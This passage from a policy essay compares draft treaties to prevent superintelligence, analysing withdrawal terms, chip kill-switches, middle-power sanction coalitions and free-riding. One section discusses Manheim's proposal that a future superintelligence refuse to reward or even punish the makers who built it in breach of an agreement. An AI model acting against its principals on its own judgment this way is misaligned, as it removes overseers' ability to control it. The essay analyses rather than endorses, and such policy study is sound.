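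A great power could also leave. Article XV of the later version requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. A state leaving to build superintelligence would hardly agree to give up its chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, and parties would want to be free to respond if an outsider built one. The shorter notice period would probably make an agreement easier to sign, but it would give enforcers a third as much time to organize.

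If the parties cannot switch off one another's chips, as Finke assumes, the material penalties for a great power would be minor, and it would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Guzman expected reputation to matter least when security is at stake. Finke adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, but it is uncertain whether they will.

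Scher and colleagues suggest three ways to make leaving the agreement harder, but left all three out of the agreement itself. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could require licenses from several parties to keep working. Or the parties could put key AI facilities in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew. A facility abroad would work like a deposit because the host would already hold what the violator stands to lose, but the host would still have to be willing to risk seizing a superpower's property.

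*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical side of eight proposals, four of which include kill-switches, but does not cover penalties for violators. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that once every chip is in a monitored facility, cutting the power will always work as a last resort. But a government that controlled the building could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on if it decided to break the agreement. A kill-switch also wouldn't affect chips that inspectors had never found. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably spot data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. That size is also the low end of what Barnett thinks it takes to train a frontier model.

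*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of Congress, would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison under the bill's domestic penalties, but its sponsors' summary sets no comparable penalty for a foreign government. That would leave each president to decide how much to give up in order to punish one.

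### A coalition that does not wait for the great powers

In late 2025 another group of researchers drafted an agreement for middle powers, countries that cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop one alone. It could start without the United States or China, and it comes closer than the MIRI drafts to creating a duty to punish. Each red line in AI research has its own penalty, which all members are supposed to impose together. The penalties rise from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

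The agreement takes effect only once its members account for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would meet both thresholds. A country that signed early would therefore not have to confront a superpower alongside only a handful of partners. But the thresholds do little to hold the coalition together after it starts, because a member of a coalition well above 20 percent could expect the others to carry on without it.

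One critic objected that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make it attractive to desert early. A drafter of the agreement called this a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for deserters. But the drafter thought the coalition would hold only if its leaders were deeply convinced that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival, because weaker motives would be easy to overcome.

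In the ten-state example, suppose the violator threatens one state with a loss of 8 unless it drops the sanctions. Deserting would spare that state both the 8 and its 2.8 share of the cost, so the penalty for deserting would have to exceed 10.8 to keep it in. If the ten have agreed to share losses from retaliation equally, the threatened state would lose only 0.8 to retaliation by staying, and a penalty above 3.6 would be enough.

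Sharing stops helping if the violator can threaten all ten. The group would then lose 108 from the sanctions to gain 100, so the members would do better to give up together. Somebody would also have to impose the penalty on a deserter at a time when a superpower had strong reason to protect that deserter.

The same critic doubted that sanctions would stop a superpower whose leaders thought superintelligence was only two to five years away, since they would accept enormous losses for a decisive advantage. The drafter found this reasonable. The hope was that severe sanctions would slow the superpower's program and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. This plan too may therefore eventually require some state to attack a determined superpower.

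### Off-switches and a future AI as the enforcer

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would make punishment so easy that hardly any state would need to volunteer for it. An international organization would keep most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities. It could halt dangerous work by cutting off access, and participating states could halt it through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone.

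Like licensed chips, the switches could also stop an innocent project. Putting the computing power under shared control would be harder, because the states that own the most would give up the most. Under the strategy, countries such as France and Britain would press reluctant states, partly by announcing in advance what would make them intervene. Until the switches existed, those countries would have to carry out such threats by ordinary means, against much stronger rivals.

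*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that the superintelligence itself, rather than a state, punish violators. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who gains by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. Manheim reasons that a system roughly aligned with human values would understand treachery and would probably learn of the agreement from its training data. It might then refuse to reward its makers, or punish them.

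This idea addresses the case in which ordinary punishment fails because a breakout is so decisive that no state can respond. No state gives anything up to punish, so none has a burden to leave to others. Even a doubtful threat could help deter a violator. In the earlier breakout example, a successful violator got 40 points, and deterrence required an 83 percent chance of detection and response. If the violator saw an even chance that its own creation would leave it with nothing, a breakout would be worth only 20 points, and the required chance of detection and response would fall to 63 percent (10/16).

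But a government tempted to break out of the agreement would try to build a system that obeyed only it. Manheim accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be disastrous for the builders, because such a system could not be trustworthy. A government already willing to defy the rest of the world might not be persuaded. The proposal also does little about hiding chips or expelling inspectors, which would happen long before a superintelligence existed that could object.

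### Whether fear of extinction would be enough

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) makes a fuller case than Barnett does that governments worried enough to restrain themselves would also enforce the limit on others. It compares the proposed agreement to wartime alliances between rivals. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The Second World War took more than 40 percent of American output in the peak year, and the paper argues that governments would also accept heavy losses to stop superintelligence if they thought it was as dangerous as the Nazis. MIRI expects some governments and companies to gamble on winning despite threats, so it says the coalition has to make superintelligence impossible to build.

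Very frightened states should be willing to join an embargo even if each new member makes success only slightly more likely, because they have so much at stake. In the ten-state example, a state that cares only about its own payoff will contribute its 2.8 if its help raises the chance of stopping the violator by enough. The required increase is 28 percentage points if the state has 10 at stake, but only about 0.3 points if it has 1,000 at stake.

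Fear helps less when a single state can do the whole job. A frightened state gains more when somebody stops the violator, but it gains just as much if that somebody is another state. Once each state has more than 28 at stake, any of them would bear the whole cost if it had to. By the logic of the cartel models, the stable group of enforcers then shrinks from three members to one, and nine states watch. If the ten cannot agree on who should act, the volunteer's dilemma gives these results:

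| Stake of each state | Chance that a given state acts | Chance that nobody acts | Average loss to each state from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8% | 93% | 27.8 |
| 100 | 13% | 24% | 24.3 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 1.9% | 18.8 |
| 10,000 | 48% | 0.15% | 14.6 |

As the stakes rise, inaction becomes rare but more disastrous. The average loss (the stake multiplied by the chance that nobody acts) falls by only about half while the stake grows more than 300-fold. Real governments can talk, so they should do better than this. They would do better still if everyone knew which state had to act, and that clarity is the main attraction of an agreement built around two powers.

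The alliances on MIRI's list also had free riders. According to Herodotus, in 479 BC the Spartans left Athens to a second Persian occupation while they finished a wall across the isthmus to protect their own territory. They marched only after an ally pointed out that the wall would be useless if the Athenian fleet joined Persia. They had feared Persia all along, but they acted when they saw that their absence could lose the war. In China, the Nationalists and Communists both saved troops for the civil war they expected to resume, and by January 1941 they were fighting each other again. The Greeks still won, as did most of the other alliances on the list.

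Governments are also unlikely to be equally afraid. MIRI finds it plausible that either the United States or China will be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other will have only enough doubt to hesitate. The more confident state would then do most of the enforcement. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. A government that put it at 1 percent would have a tenth as much reason to help with enforcement, and one that privately agreed with the experts could pretend to be just as skeptical to avoid doing its share.

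MIRI warns that fear might also lead states with their own computing hardware to abandon the agreement and race if they were not certain they could stop a rival's project.

MIRI accepts that the comparison with wartime alliances is imperfect, because the danger from AI is less clear than an invasion and does not come from a hostile state.

### The drafts compared

| Draft | Who must punish | What triggers punishment | Who bears the loss | What happens to abstainers | If the United States or China is the violator |
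|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Nobody, though any party may | Credible evidence or a Council finding | Whoever acts | Nothing, unless they supply chips or help with banned research | It can block inspections and findings, so others must act without the Council |
| Treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* | Nobody, though any party may | Credible evidence or a Council finding | Whoever acts, though all parties fund the agency | No penalty for staying out | A majority of the Council can outvote it |
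| Middle-power agreement | All members together | Crossing a listed red line | All members, who also share retaliation | Heavy penalties, suggested but not in the first version | Members impose sanctions, but it can press them one by one |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | The organization, with states as a backstop | Dangerous work beyond agreed limits | Little for anyone once the switches exist | Matters less, because stopping the work takes little effort | Switches work only on computing power it has handed over |
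| Manheim's proposal | A future superintelligence | A successful breakout | No state except the violator | Does not arise | The same as for any other violator |
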